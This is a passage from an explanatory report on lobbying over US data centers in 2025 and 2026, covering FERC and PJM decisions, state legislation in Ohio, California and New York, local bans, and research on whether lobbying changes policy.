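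The board can also start the process itself. It told PJM to have a faster route for new power plants ready by August 2026. PJM posted draft terms on January 29, consulted interested parties and incorporated their feedback before filing (FERC, 2026). Changing a few words before the filing can affect which projects qualify, and lobbying reports do not have to show who asked for the change.

On July 27, PJM's board told staff to set up a registry of large loads and file plans for an interim service for data centers that connect before enough power plants are built, according to GridBeyond's *PJM Board directs FERC filing on Reliability Backstop Procurement*. PJM filed the interim plan on August 13. Large customers could connect without first securing enough new capacity, but PJM would cut the uncovered part of their demand early in a shortage, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response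 to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. For example, if a 500 MW data center brought 300 MW of new capacity, PJM could cut the other 200 MW early.

PJM's plan offered data centers a faster start in return for less dependable power. FERC rejected most of it on October 9. The commission said the plan for cutting power intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Power producers had made a similar argument about equal treatment in the earlier rulemaking, but this does not show that their comments decided the matter.

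FERC had also rejected a request from PJM's independent market monitor, which argued that connecting data centers without enough capacity would make service worse for everyone else. RTO Insider reports that the commission found the monitor had not proved its case but acknowledged that it had raised very important issues. FERC has therefore not required PJM to turn away data centers that lack enough capacity. It has also not accepted PJM's plan to connect them on weaker terms, and PJM's November filing is its latest attempt to settle how they connect.

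### Former FERC commissioners

Knowledge of these procedures is valuable to the industry. As of February 2026, Tanglis and O'Grady listed three former FERC commissioners at firms they link to the data center industry. The three have quite different roles.

| Former official | Role in February 2026 | Link to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Glick, former chairman | Principal of the consulting firm GQS New Energy Strategies | The firm represents the Data Center Coalition in PJM's member process |
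| Allison Clements, former commissioner | Partner at the consulting firm ASG | Tanglis and O'Grady say the firm works to promote data centers |
| Neil Chatterjee, former chairman | Member of the advisory board of AiDASH | The company makes tools for electric utilities |

Glick's case is the clearest, since his firm works for a named data center client in a process that directly affects data centers. Chatterjee's link is weak because he advises AiDASH, which sells to utilities, rather than representing a data center company. None of these roles is evidence of wrongdoing, and a former regulator may help a client write a proposal that works better for the grid. But a client helped by a former FERC chairman probably has an advantage over a small consumer group. Work within PJM also does not appear in federal lobbying reports.

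### The AI Infrastructure Coalition

Tanglis and O'Grady noted that the AI Infrastructure Coalition had not appeared in any lobbying report by February 2026, three months after its launch. Its stated aim is to "collectively shape the future of AI infrastructure policy". It includes technology and energy companies, such as Microsoft and Duke Energy, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its base is broader than the Data Center Coalition's because it combines companies that use, supply and finance data centers.

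The group's lack of reports could be lawful. A group that runs advertisements, publishes research and brings its members together need not register if nobody it pays meets the definition of a lobbyist. Its members can also lobby for the same policies under their own names. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema, one of the group's two chairs, may not lobby Congress until January 2027 because former senators must wait two years after leaving office. She can still speak publicly and advise the group's members.

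### Campaign money and the midterms

Quarterly lobbying reports also leave out campaign contributions. Lobbyists and the organizations that employ them list these in separate reports twice a year, and political committees report what they raise and spend to the Federal Election Commission. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors and the candidates they support or oppose, but they do not have to say which policies they hope to advance.

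Campaign money spent to influence data center policy is hard to identify, because a donor to a group that opposes AI regulation may want more data centers, fewer safety rules for AI models, or both. Candidates also divide differently on the two issues. One can favor strict safety rules for AI and welcome a data center to the district, while another opposes both. Counting all AI campaign money as data center spending would overstate the total, as would counting a technology company's whole lobbying budget.

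AI and data centers both featured in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won the House and the Senate. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring AI safety did well. It also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results for these groups' candidates are therefore weak evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation, and even weaker evidence of what they thought about data centers.

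The change of control may affect data center policy more than any campaign group's record. Senate Democrats who blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act because they wanted a mandate will be in the majority from January 2027. They will still need 60 votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and either President Trump's approval or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

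## Lobbying in the states

States and localities control much of what makes a data center possible or profitable, whatever Congress and FERC decide. Legislatures grant tax breaks, state commissions approve retail electricity rates, state agencies issue environmental permits, and local governments decide what developers may build where. According to Bisnow, technology companies are therefore moving their political effort toward statehouses and city halls. The Data Center Coalition began working at the local level in Virginia in 2024 and had expanded to Texas, Ohio, Pennsylvania and a few other states by mid-2026.

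By May 15, 2026, legislators in at least 39 states had introduced bills that year with "data center" in the title or summary, and ten states had enacted at least one, according to a count by the legal information company LexisNexis.

A single tax break can be worth far more than the cost of the lobbying that protects it. If a company buys $1 billion of servers in a state with a 7% sales tax, a full exemption saves it $70 million and a half exemption saves $35 million. By comparison, the Data Center Coalition spent about $480,000 on federal lobbying in spring 2026.

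### What Ohio and California lobbyists disclose

California's rules resemble the federal ones. Businesses and groups that lobby must report their total spending every quarter, but they do not have to break it down by bill, according to *The Data Center Backlash Is Here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026), from the news organization CalMatters.

In Ohio, lobbyists and their employers register with the legislature's ethics committee. Three times a year, they list the bills on which they actively advocated. They report certain spending on officials, such as meals and gifts, but not what employers pay their lobbyists.

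| Records | How often | Subject of the lobbying | Cost of the lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Every three months | Free-text description | One total for all issues |
| California | Every three months | Bills and other matters | One total for all issues |
| Ohio | Every four months | Bills | No total |

Researchers can therefore use Ohio's records to count the lobbyists and clients on a bill, but not to estimate what the lobbying cost. California's records give spending totals for each organization, but these have the same weakness as the federal totals.

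### How a study commission became a 50-page bill in Ohio

Ohio has more than 200 data centers, and it exempts equipment and construction materials for approved projects from sales tax. In 2025 the exemption cost the state almost $1.57 billion, nearly 12 times what officials had expected, according to Trau (2026), in *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal*. The legislature voted to end the exemption in its last budget, but Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed the repeal. Lawmakers spent months debating whether to override him, and in March technology companies and unions urged them to keep the exemption, according to WYSU's *Big tech, unions ask Ohio leader to leave data center tax break* (2026).

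House Bill 646 began as a much smaller measure that would have created a commission to study data centers, with members appointed by the governor and the leaders of both chambers, according to the state's *H.B. 646 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, 2026). The House passed it 97 to 0 on March 18, 2026. Local governments had little reason to object to a study, and the Ohio Township Association lists itself as a supporter in *House Bill 646* (2026).

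Pressure on the tax break grew that spring. After the tax department published the exemption's cost, DeWine stopped granting it to new projects. On June 4, lawmakers questioned lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for hours. The lobbyists defended their companies' long-term investments and said utilities, regulators or local governments were better placed to deal with some of the problems, according to WYSU's *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio* (2026).

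Six days later the Senate took up a new version of House Bill 646 that ran to nearly 50 pages. WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* (2026) and Route Fifty's *Ohio lawmakers introduce sweeping new data center legislation* (2026) describe its main terms:

- The sales tax exemption for new projects would fall from 100% to 50%. Projects that built on brownfields (previously developed, often polluted land) and brought their own power could get 75%.
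- Local governments could waive no more than 50% of a data center's property tax.
- Utilities would have to propose separate rates for data centers, so that these customers paid for the generation, transmission and distribution they needed.
- Data centers would have to recycle their cooling water in closed loops or follow best practices for conserving it.
- Nondisclosure agreements would not override public records law, which, as the Senate's finance chairman conceded, was already the case.

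The new tax rate would not have applied to Amazon, Google and Meta, which signed contracts with the state when John Kasich was governor. The contracts exempt anything the companies build in Ohio until at least 2055 for Amazon, 2056 for Meta and 2058 for Google, according to documents described in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Payne, 2026). Senator Kent Smith, a Democrat, said that because of these deals, 76% of the market would remain exempt even if the legislature abolished the exemption. If the three companies' share of the tax savings is also 76%, halving the exemption for everyone else would have saved the state at most about $190 million a year at 2025 levels.

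### Who lobbied on House Bill 646

Companies and groups hired hundreds of lobbyists to influence Ohio's data center legislation, according to a review of state records that the news organization Signal Ohio published on October 15 (Tobias and Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio data center legislation drew hordes of lobbyists*).

An earlier Signal Ohio review found that the Data Center Coalition and its members had at least 51 lobbyists in Ohio, including 19 for Google and 14 for Meta. The data center developers QTS, CyrusOne and Vantage had their own lobbyists, and at least 19 law and lobbying firms had registered for companies that build data centers. The figure of 51 covers only the industry, while the later figure of "hundreds" covers lobbying on the legislation, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

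Some of the lobbyists had close ties to the people making the decisions. Amazon hired Michael Hall, DeWine's former chief of staff, and Aligned Data Centers hired the manager of DeWine's 2022 campaign. Google's lobbyists included Spencer Gross, and a former partner at his firm is chief of staff to House Speaker Matt Huffman. Signal Ohio notes that none of this is illegal or unusual.

The number of lobbyists who named House Bill 646 doesn't show how many of them opposed it, because the lists don't give positions and the bill kept its number when its contents changed. A group that supported the study commission in March and a company that fought the new electricity rates in June would both list "House Bill 646".

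It is also unclear when lobbyists began working on the bill. Ohio's middle reporting period runs from May through August, which covers the weeks before and after the rewrite. A lobbyist who first listed the bill in that period may have started in early May, when it still proposed a study commission, or in mid-June. Registration dates don't resolve this, because they mark when a lobbyist began working for a client rather than on a particular bill. Someone who already lobbied for Google on taxes could have started on House Bill 646 months or years after registering. Comparing the bill lists for January to April with those for May to August would identify the lobbyists who worked on the original version, but it would not show when in the later period the others started.

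The industry also appealed to the public. The Data Center Coalition created a nonprofit, Connected Ohio, which spent more than $10,000 in its first weeks of advertising on Facebook. The ads credited data centers with supporting 84,000 jobs in Ohio. Josh Levi, the Coalition's president, said the group exists to educate people and does not take part in political campaigns.

### Why the Ohio bill stalled

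The bill did not have enough votes in either chamber when lawmakers left for the summer. The main dispute was over the tax break, and some of the resistance came from House Republicans who thought even half an exemption was too generous. Huffman described their view: "We don't think we should be granting tax exemptions to multi-billion dollar corporations." He himself seemed willing to accept a 50% exemption in return for better behavior. He said overriding DeWine's veto was impractical because opposition from labor unions kept too many members from voting for it.

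The Ohio Manufacturers' Association objected to the electricity rules. In *Rushed HB 646 is ‘Opposite of Customer Protection’* (2026), it accepted that customers should pay the costs they cause but argued that separate rates for one industry are discriminatory and could lead to similar treatment of factories. Steelmakers, by contrast, had welcomed a similar approach in Congress, a bill that covered only data centers, because it left them out.

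They also disliked how data centers would pay. Under the bill, utilities could set minimum charges, which a data center would owe even if it used less power than it had asked for. John Seryak, an energy engineer who advises the association, told senators that this could inflate utilities' forecasts of demand. Utilities might then build lines that nobody needed, and the regional grid might pay more for generating capacity. Seryak preferred letting large customers pay for upgrades in advance. In the earlier invented example, the data center would pay the whole $300 million before the utility built anything, so other customers would owe nothing if it closed. However, this approach covers only lines and substations, not new power plants or a rise in the market price of power. Utilities would probably resist it, as the Edison Electric Institute did in the FERC proceeding.

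Senator Bill Blessing, a Republican who wants to end the tax break, called the alliance of labor and business "very formidable" and said that lobbying might be to blame if the legislature failed to act again. The unions' effect on the veto override is evidence for his view. The failure of House Bill 646 is weaker evidence, because some of its opponents wanted to be tougher on the industry. DeWine had also already frozen the exemption for new projects, so a developer without an existing contract might have done better with the bill's 50% exemption than with none.

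As of November 24, Ohio had not passed the bill. Huffman called it "a good bill" that needed some fine-tuning, and Senate President Rob McColley said everything was up for discussion in the final weeks of the session, according to The Highland County Press' *Will Ohio lawmakers pass data center legislation during lame duck?* A rival bill from Blessing and Smith, which had its first hearing in November, would end new sales tax exemptions from October 2027. Some of the lobbying in the final weeks favored regulation, with at least one consumer group, Ohio Citizen Action, campaigning for House Bill 646 in *Ohioans shouldn’t foot the bill for data centers*.

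### California in 2025

California's legislature considered four data center bills in 2025, and only a weakened version of one became law. Two died in the legislature. One would have made data centers publish their power use, and the other would have encouraged them to use more clean energy, according to Water News Network's *California Lawmakers Send Weaker Proposals for Data Centers to Gov. Newsom*.

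Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed another bill, which would have required proposed data centers to estimate their water use. Newsom said he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements" without understanding the effect on businesses and consumers, according to GovTech's *Newsom Faces New Data Center Test as Backlash Builds*. The bill he signed, SB 57, only directs the state's Public Utilities Commission to study how data centers affect other customers' costs.

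Wu (2025), who covers California for Bloomberg Government, reports in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying the state's government in the first half of 2025. Wu counts blocking energy rules for data centers among their biggest wins. The $2.5 million covers the companies' lobbying on every subject, so how much they spent to block those rules is unknown.

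### Who spent what in California in 2026

The legislature took up seven data center bills in 2026. Ortiz and Johnson reviewed lobbying reports for the first half of that year and found large differences among the organizations involved.

| Organization | Period in 2026 | Total lobbying in California |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) | April to June | $2.86 million |
| Amazon | January to June | More than $500,000 |
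| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | January to June | More than $100,000 |
| Anthropic | January to June | Nearly $90,000 |
| Data Center Coalition | January to June | About $60,000 |

PG&E spent by far the most, and Ortiz and Johnson describe it as leading the companies that back data center construction. But PG&E told them that less than 5% of its spending, or at most $143,000, went to data center issues. Companies rarely give such estimates, and outsiders cannot check this one. If it is right, PG&E's spending on data centers was much closer to the trade groups' than its total spending was.

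Amazon's total likewise covers 33 pieces of legislation, including bills on antitrust and AI. Anthropic said it neither supported nor opposed any specific California bill, although it paid a lobbyist who worked on data centers. The Data Center Coalition's $60,000 is the smallest sum in the table, but probably the one with the largest share spent on data centers. The coalition opposed nearly every bill that would regulate them.

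Adding PG&E's federal and California totals could count some money twice, since some organizations' federal reports include state lobbying.

California's reports do not list Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI as lobbying legislators directly on data centers in that session. Trade groups did it for them, so a count of clients in California would leave out four of the companies with the most at stake. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, called the trade groups "a mouthpiece for the tech industry". Ahmad Thomas, who heads the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, said his side was trying to "ground the conversation in reality" about how much people rely on data centers.

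Utilities had their own interest in the bills. Freedman pointed out that data centers give utilities a historic opportunity to expand the grid, and existing rules spread the cost of new transmission lines among all customers. Business groups answered that the bills would delay essential infrastructure and treat data centers worse than other construction, much as the Data Center Coalition had argued in Washington.

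### The seven California laws

On August 28, legislators announced a compromise with Newsom on the two main electricity bills. Both passed on August 31, the last day of the session. On September 21, Newsom signed seven data center bills (Maxwell 2026, *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*). The descriptions in the table draw on Ortiz and Johnson, the law firm Pillsbury (2026), GovTech, and KTVU's *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills*.

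| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| SB 886 and AB 2383 | Special electricity rates and terms, with data centers paying for the grid upgrades they trigger |
| SB 1168 | A review by state regulators, meant to protect other customers from higher rates |
| AB 2469 | Developers disclose how much water a new data center is likely to use |
| AB 2619 | Existing data centers report their water use |
| AB 1577 | Further disclosure of the resources data centers use |
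| SB 887 | Environmental review of every project, with faster approval for those that meet water and energy standards |

The California electricity laws require the state's commission to write such rules, while the federal Ratepayer Protection Act would only make states consider them. A data center that fails to use the power it asked for, or leaves early, can be charged for the resulting costs. Developers must also disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data center elsewhere.

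Some terms favor developers. Utilities can sign interim agreements before the commission finishes its work, and a data center with its own zero-emission power can pay less toward new generation. In Pillsbury's view, companies accept more of the cost in return for a clearer path to construction. Lobbyists may have won some of these terms, but the spending reports cannot show whether they did.

None of the seven bills failed, although the industry lobbied hard in both years. CalMatters' *Newsom clamps down on California data centers* (2026) describes the signings as a pivot from Newsom's earlier vetoes as public opposition grew. Assemblymember Diane Papan, who wrote two of the bills, said legislators were in "a totally different environment this year", with some communities wanting no data centers at all. SB 886 passed by wide margins, 28 to 10 in the Senate and 49 to 7 in the Assembly, according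 to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

### New York's pause

New York went further on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 62, which temporarily pauses certain state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers. The pause gives the state time to write broader rules and prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which examines the effects of a whole class of projects instead of one site. New York is also reconsidering its tax incentives and how utilities divide costs among customers.

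The order applies only to specified state permits for the largest new projects, so smaller data centers and projects that need none of those permits could presumably continue. It still follows Food & Water Watch's argument for settling the rules before construction.

An executive order imposed the halt. The legislature separately passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which Hochul had not signed by early September. Bisnow reported in June that legislators were close to approving a one-year moratorium, presumably in this bill.

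That difference helps explain how New York acted while Ohio's bill stalled. Hochul could impose the pause without winning a majority for every detail of a long bill. DeWine's freeze on Ohio's tax exemption was also a governor's decision, and it took effect while the legislature was still arguing. But a governor can usually withdraw an executive order as easily as sign one, so opponents of New York's pause can focus on lobbying the governor.

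Texas is screening projects instead of halting them. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the ownership, incentives, and electricity and water use of data centers that had asked to connect to the state's main grid. The grid's waiting list had passed 400 gigawatts, according to Bisnow, and developers will probably never build much of that.

### Failed moratoriums and local votes

Maine nearly adopted a statewide moratorium before New York's order. Its legislature approved LD 307 in April 2026, but the bill did not become law. It would have frozen approvals for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, while a council of officials and experts planned for future development. A moratorium proposal in Oklahoma also failed.

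Opponents have done better locally. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban on data centers, which Bisnow calls the first ballot measure of its kind. Other local governments acted without a popular vote. Ortiz and Johnson report that hundreds of cities had considered or passed bans on projects in 2026, and that Pittsburg, in the San Francisco Bay Area, backed away from earlier approvals after a public outcry.

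On November 3, voters in 18 Ohio communities approved all 21 ballot questions on restricting or blocking data centers. In some places 70% to 80% of voters favored the restrictions. In *Voters want data center regulation*, published by the research group Policy Matters Ohio, Stein (2026) treats the results as a warning to legislators not to make local regulation harder. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, a Democrat, supports a conditional moratorium, under which new projects would have to cover their own utility costs, use union labor and meet environmental standards. Much of that would need the legislature's agreement.

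The 21 results are strong evidence of opposition in those communities but weaker evidence about Ohio as a whole, because a question is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project. They also show the limits of lobbying in Columbus, since a company can win over a committee there and still lose a vote in the township where it wants to build. Spending more on local campaigns may not help either. Sam Bernhardt of Food & Water Watch told Bisnow that a large corporation trying to decide a local election would provoke a backlash and help its opponents.

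## Why lobbying rose and whether it changes decisions

Four explanations for the rise in data center lobbying fit at least some of the evidence. Companies are building more, officials are proposing more rules, the public has turned against new projects, and some lobbyists have probably started calling their existing energy work data center work. The explanations overlap because construction provokes opposition, which leads to proposals that companies want to influence.

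### More construction

Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026, according to Levy. Companies investing that much have a lot to lose if the rules change. Matthew Leggett, an energy lobbyist at the law firm K&L Gates, told Cama that investors need conditions for a project to stay favorable for a long time. Leggett also said that construction has raised new questions for policymakers, including some in regions that had never dealt with data centers.

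Construction alone does not explain the timing well. Demand for computing rose sharply after late 2022, but the number of federal lobbyists naming data centers barely increased in 2023. Data centers take time to plan, which may explain some of the delay. A company building one also has little reason to pay a lobbyist until a government might help or hinder it.

### More government proposals

Four political scientists tested whether government activity draws lobbyists, using more than 45,000 federal lobbying reports from 1996 to 2000. At the time, registrants filed every six months, under 74 issue codes much like today's. The researchers matched most of the codes to a database of congressional hearings, and some to federal spending and to census counts of businesses. They could then compare whether lobbying was heavier in fields with more businesses, as expected if industry size drives it,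 or in fields with more hearings, as expected if government attention does.

| What the model takes into account | Extra reports by organizations per hearing | Extra reports by outside firms per hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings only | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Hearings, federal spending and number of businesses | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| All of these and the earlier level of lobbying | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The last row is the strictest test because it shows whether hearings predict more lobbying than a field already had. They still did, though the result for organizations' own reports was borderline. Federal spending had a small effect, and the number of businesses had no clear one. Lobbying reported by outside firms responded more, presumably because hiring a firm is quicker than opening a Washington office.

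The study's strictest test covered only 21 issue areas in two periods, and lobbying in most areas barely changed during those years. The study therefore mainly shows that areas with many hearings have more lobbyists than areas with few. It is weaker evidence about what happens when attention to one issue suddenly grows. Lobbyists can also persuade Congress to hold a hearing, and the researchers accept that hearings and lobbying influence each other.

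A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), again found that hearings mattered more than spending, and that much lobbying responds to regulation. It also found that in areas where presidents are traditionally active, presidential activity draws lobbying away from Congress and lowers the total. Data center lobbying, however, has so far grown even though the White House has been very active, perhaps because Congress was also busy with the subject.

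Government activity is a plausible explanation for the rise in lobbying between spring 2025 and spring 2026. FERC's proceeding on large loads began in October 2025, Sanders called for a national halt late that year, and the Ratepayer Protection Act followed in June 2026. Electric cooperatives and developers therefore had far more to lobby about in spring 2026 than a year earlier.

This explanation fits the Data Center Coalition less well, because the Coalition's spending nearly tripled between July and September 2025, before any of those three events. The Coalition may have anticipated them, or it may have been responding to other policy, such as the White House's plans for AI, which it commented on that year.

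### Public opposition

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Data center hate is snowballing*, that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. The groups were active in 49 states.

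The tracker belongs to 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems for weaknesses, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* (2026), though the tracker's name suggests a campaign group. The tracker has followed disputes since 2023. Its free summary gives totals, but the project-level data must be bought, so most readers cannot check which projects are on the list or why.

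The 75 projects include both cancellations and delays. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, counted roughly 25 cancellations over local opposition in the same quarter. If the two counts use similar standards, about two-thirds of the 75 were delays. The $130 billion is the total value of the projects rather than the amount lost, so a $2 billion data center that opens six months late adds the full $2 billion.

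It can be hard to tell whether opposition caused a project's withdrawal or delay. In Wake County, North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250 MW data center after residents protested and signed petitions. The company blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, which had pushed back construction. Data Center Watch notes that regulation and a shortage of grid capacity also delay projects. The count of 833 opposition groups may also overstate the growth in active opponents, if some are existing organizations that added data centers to their concerns. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, for example, back a coalition of 500 groups that opposes unrestrained construction.

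Kevin O'Leary, an investor behind a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national groups that oppose data centers. Rogelberg reports that experts see little evidence for this and consider the opposition organic.

Polling supports the experts' view. In June and July 2026, 61% of US adults opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49% in February and March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Support fell from 21% to 14%, and the other 25% took neither side. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed. The research company SSRS surveyed 1,320 adult citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

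People's views of AI itself hardly changed in those months. In the later survey, 39% expected AI to be bad for the country over the next decade, compared with 42% in the earlier one, a difference within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were also about as likely to oppose a local data center as people who never used it. The growing opposition therefore seems to be more about the buildings and their effects on the neighborhood than about AI.

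Elected officials respond to opposition to data centers, which gives companies and utilities a reason to lobby. Patrick Drupp of the Sierra Club told Cama that members of Congress were reacting to pressure from constituents. According to Cama, demand for action is also moving up from city halls and county commissions to Washington. State legislators filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, according to Data Center Watch.

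The timing suggests that opposition contributed more to the growth in 2026 than to the growth in 2025. A Heatmap poll from about September 2025 found Americans roughly evenly divided over data centers, according to Gizmodo, and the Data Center Coalition had already increased its spending by then. A better test would be to check whether each organization began reporting data center lobbying just after a local fight, a new bill or a new project of its own.

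### New descriptions of existing work

Elizabeth Whitney said almost all her clients now lobby on data centers, which could mean that they are doing new work or that they are describing old work in new terms. Relabeling probably explains part of the growth in POLITICO's count, but it could explain all of it only if the 2025 search had missed more organizations than it found.

Existing lobbyists probably took on most of the additional work. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of federal lobbyists on all subjects grew by 5%, from 13,028 to 13,699, while the number naming data centers grew by 165%. But a lobbyist who worked on pipelines in 2024 and on data centers in 2025 has still changed jobs in a real sense, without adding to the total number of lobbyists.

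If the rise came only from relabeling, the total number of energy and utility clients would stay about the same, but some of them would move into the data center count. The bills they named and the offices they contacted would change little. A real increase would bring new clients, new bills or more contacts with bodies that oversee data centers.

### How often lobbying changes policy

More lobbying does not necessarily mean more influence. The broadest evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), which followed 98 federal issues for about four years each, starting between 1999 and 2002.

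Most studies of lobbying choose famous cases, and those tend to be cases where something happened. To avoid this, the researchers drew organizations at random from lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. The answers ranged from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays for clinical social work in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials to establish who was on each side.

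| Result | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

The existing policy survived four years on about 60% of the issues. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying budgets, the side that spent more got what it wanted 52% of the time. The side that gave more in campaign contributions got what it wanted 47% of the time. The correlations between an organization's resources and its success were all below 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

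They give several reasons why rich organizations do not win more often. When one powerful group pushes for a change, others organize to stop it. Rich and poor groups also often work on the same side, so they win or lose together. For instance, telecommunications companies funded a campaign to end a telephone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican American groups, who agreed that the tax was bad for their members. The campaign failed. Data center developers and building trades unions have a similar partnership.

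Existing policy may also favor the rich already, because they won earlier fights over it. A company that likes the current rules only has to prevent changes to them. A data center company, for example, might defend a sales tax exemption or a rule that spreads the cost of new power lines across all customers.

Resources did matter when the two sides were badly mismatched, which happened on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy who had a large advantage won on six of seven issues, and challengers who had a large advantage won some change on five of 12. In the researchers' statistical model, moving from a weak position to a strong one raised defenders' chance of keeping the existing policy for two years from 76% to 94%. It raised challengers' chance of changing policy from 17% to 32%, but that effect had disappeared after four years.

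### How a small effect can bring a large return

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimated what lobbying money did for energy companies in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. It is especially relevant to data centers because it covers electric utilities and disputes over energy regulation.

Kang split bills into separate policies, since Congress often drops a section from one bill and passes it in another. A solar tax credit, for example, failed as part of an energy bill and then passed in the bank bailout. Of the 538 policies in the study, Congress enacted 45, or 8.4%. More than 70% never got out of committee.

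Lobbying reports do not divide spending among policies, so Kang estimated the division. Kang grouped the main companies and associations into four coalitions, for coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables, and assumed that each coalition spends money on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar in expected benefit. Kang then looked for the values that best matched what the coalitions lobbied on, what they spent in total and what Congress enacted.

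On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.054 percentage points. The coalitions still earned an average return of 137% to 152% on their lobbying spending because the policies were worth so much.

Kang estimates that an average policy was worth $802 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on. Suppose that a policy the coalition wants has an 8.4% chance of passing without lobbying and an 8.49% chance with it (both chances are invented for the example).

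1. Without lobbying, the policy is worth 8.4% of $802 million on average, or about $67.4 million.
2. With lobbying, it is worth 8.49% of $802 million, or about $68.1 million.
3. The difference is about $722,000. After subtracting the $292,000 cost, the coalition is $430,000 ahead, a return of 147%.

If the coalition lobbied this way for 1,000 such policies, it would spend $292 million and, on average, get about one more policy through than without lobbying. That one policy would more than pay for all the lobbying. In the other 999 cases the lobbying would make no difference, so someone who studied a handful of them would probably conclude that it was useless.

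The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical data center described earlier, which saves $9 million a year, or $270 million over 30 years, if all ratepayers share the cost of its grid upgrade. Raising the chance of such a rule by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $270,000 to the owner, so spending $100,000 on lobbying to do so would make sense. A household that stands to lose $10 a year would lose $300 over the same period, so the same change in the odds is worth 30 cents to it. All the other customers together stand to lose as much as the data center gains, but none of them has much reason to act alone, so consumer groups have to bring together many customers with small stakes before they can lobby.

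Kang also found that lobbying against a policy worked much better than lobbying for one. A coalition that spent $3 million unopposed could lower a policy's chances by up to about 1.2 percentage points, but could raise them by only 0.05 points. When coalitions opposed each other, about 20% of their effects canceled out. Data center companies and steelmakers disagreed about the Ratepayer Protection Act's narrower scope, so some of their lobbying probably canceled out too.

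Kang acknowledges that the advantage of opposing a policy may disappear under a different assumption about how money affects a policy's chances. The estimate of high returns also assumes that coalitions divide their money sensibly, so the true returns could be lower if companies lobby partly out of habit or to reassure shareholders. The model does not include environmental groups as players, although they are important in disputes over data centers.

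Lobbying might also have a large effect that the study could not detect, because Kang started with policies that members of Congress had already introduced. In a later article, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, Kang (2015) warned that lobbyists may shape which policies Congress discusses, and that their presence may discourage some proposals. The small average effect therefore does not show that a ban on lobbying would leave policy unchanged.

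Lobbying may matter more on a few bills with very high stakes than the average implies. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a *Nature Climate Change* analysis of lobbying on the 2009 American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have been among the most comprehensive climate laws ever. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain, which agrees with Kang's finding about opposition. A national data center moratorium would also have very high stakes, but the climate bill was one unusual case, and results from it may not carry over.

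### Whether lobbying is holding off a national moratorium

Cama wrote in July that lobbying had not stopped officials from acting on data centers but was "at least keeping national moratorium demands at bay". The companies have a reason to oppose a moratorium, and research suggests that preventing a change is easier than bringing one about.

President Trump's support for the industry could explain the same result. Levy describes him as perhaps its biggest booster, and Trump has said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want a large data center for the jobs and taxes. In the model by Baumgartner and colleagues, a proposal to change policy had a 6% chance of some success within two years if the administration defended the existing policy, and a 24% chance if it did not. Policy changed significantly in that time on only one of the 18 issues where the administration defended it. A moratorium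 bill would therefore probably fail in this Congress even if no company lobbied against it.

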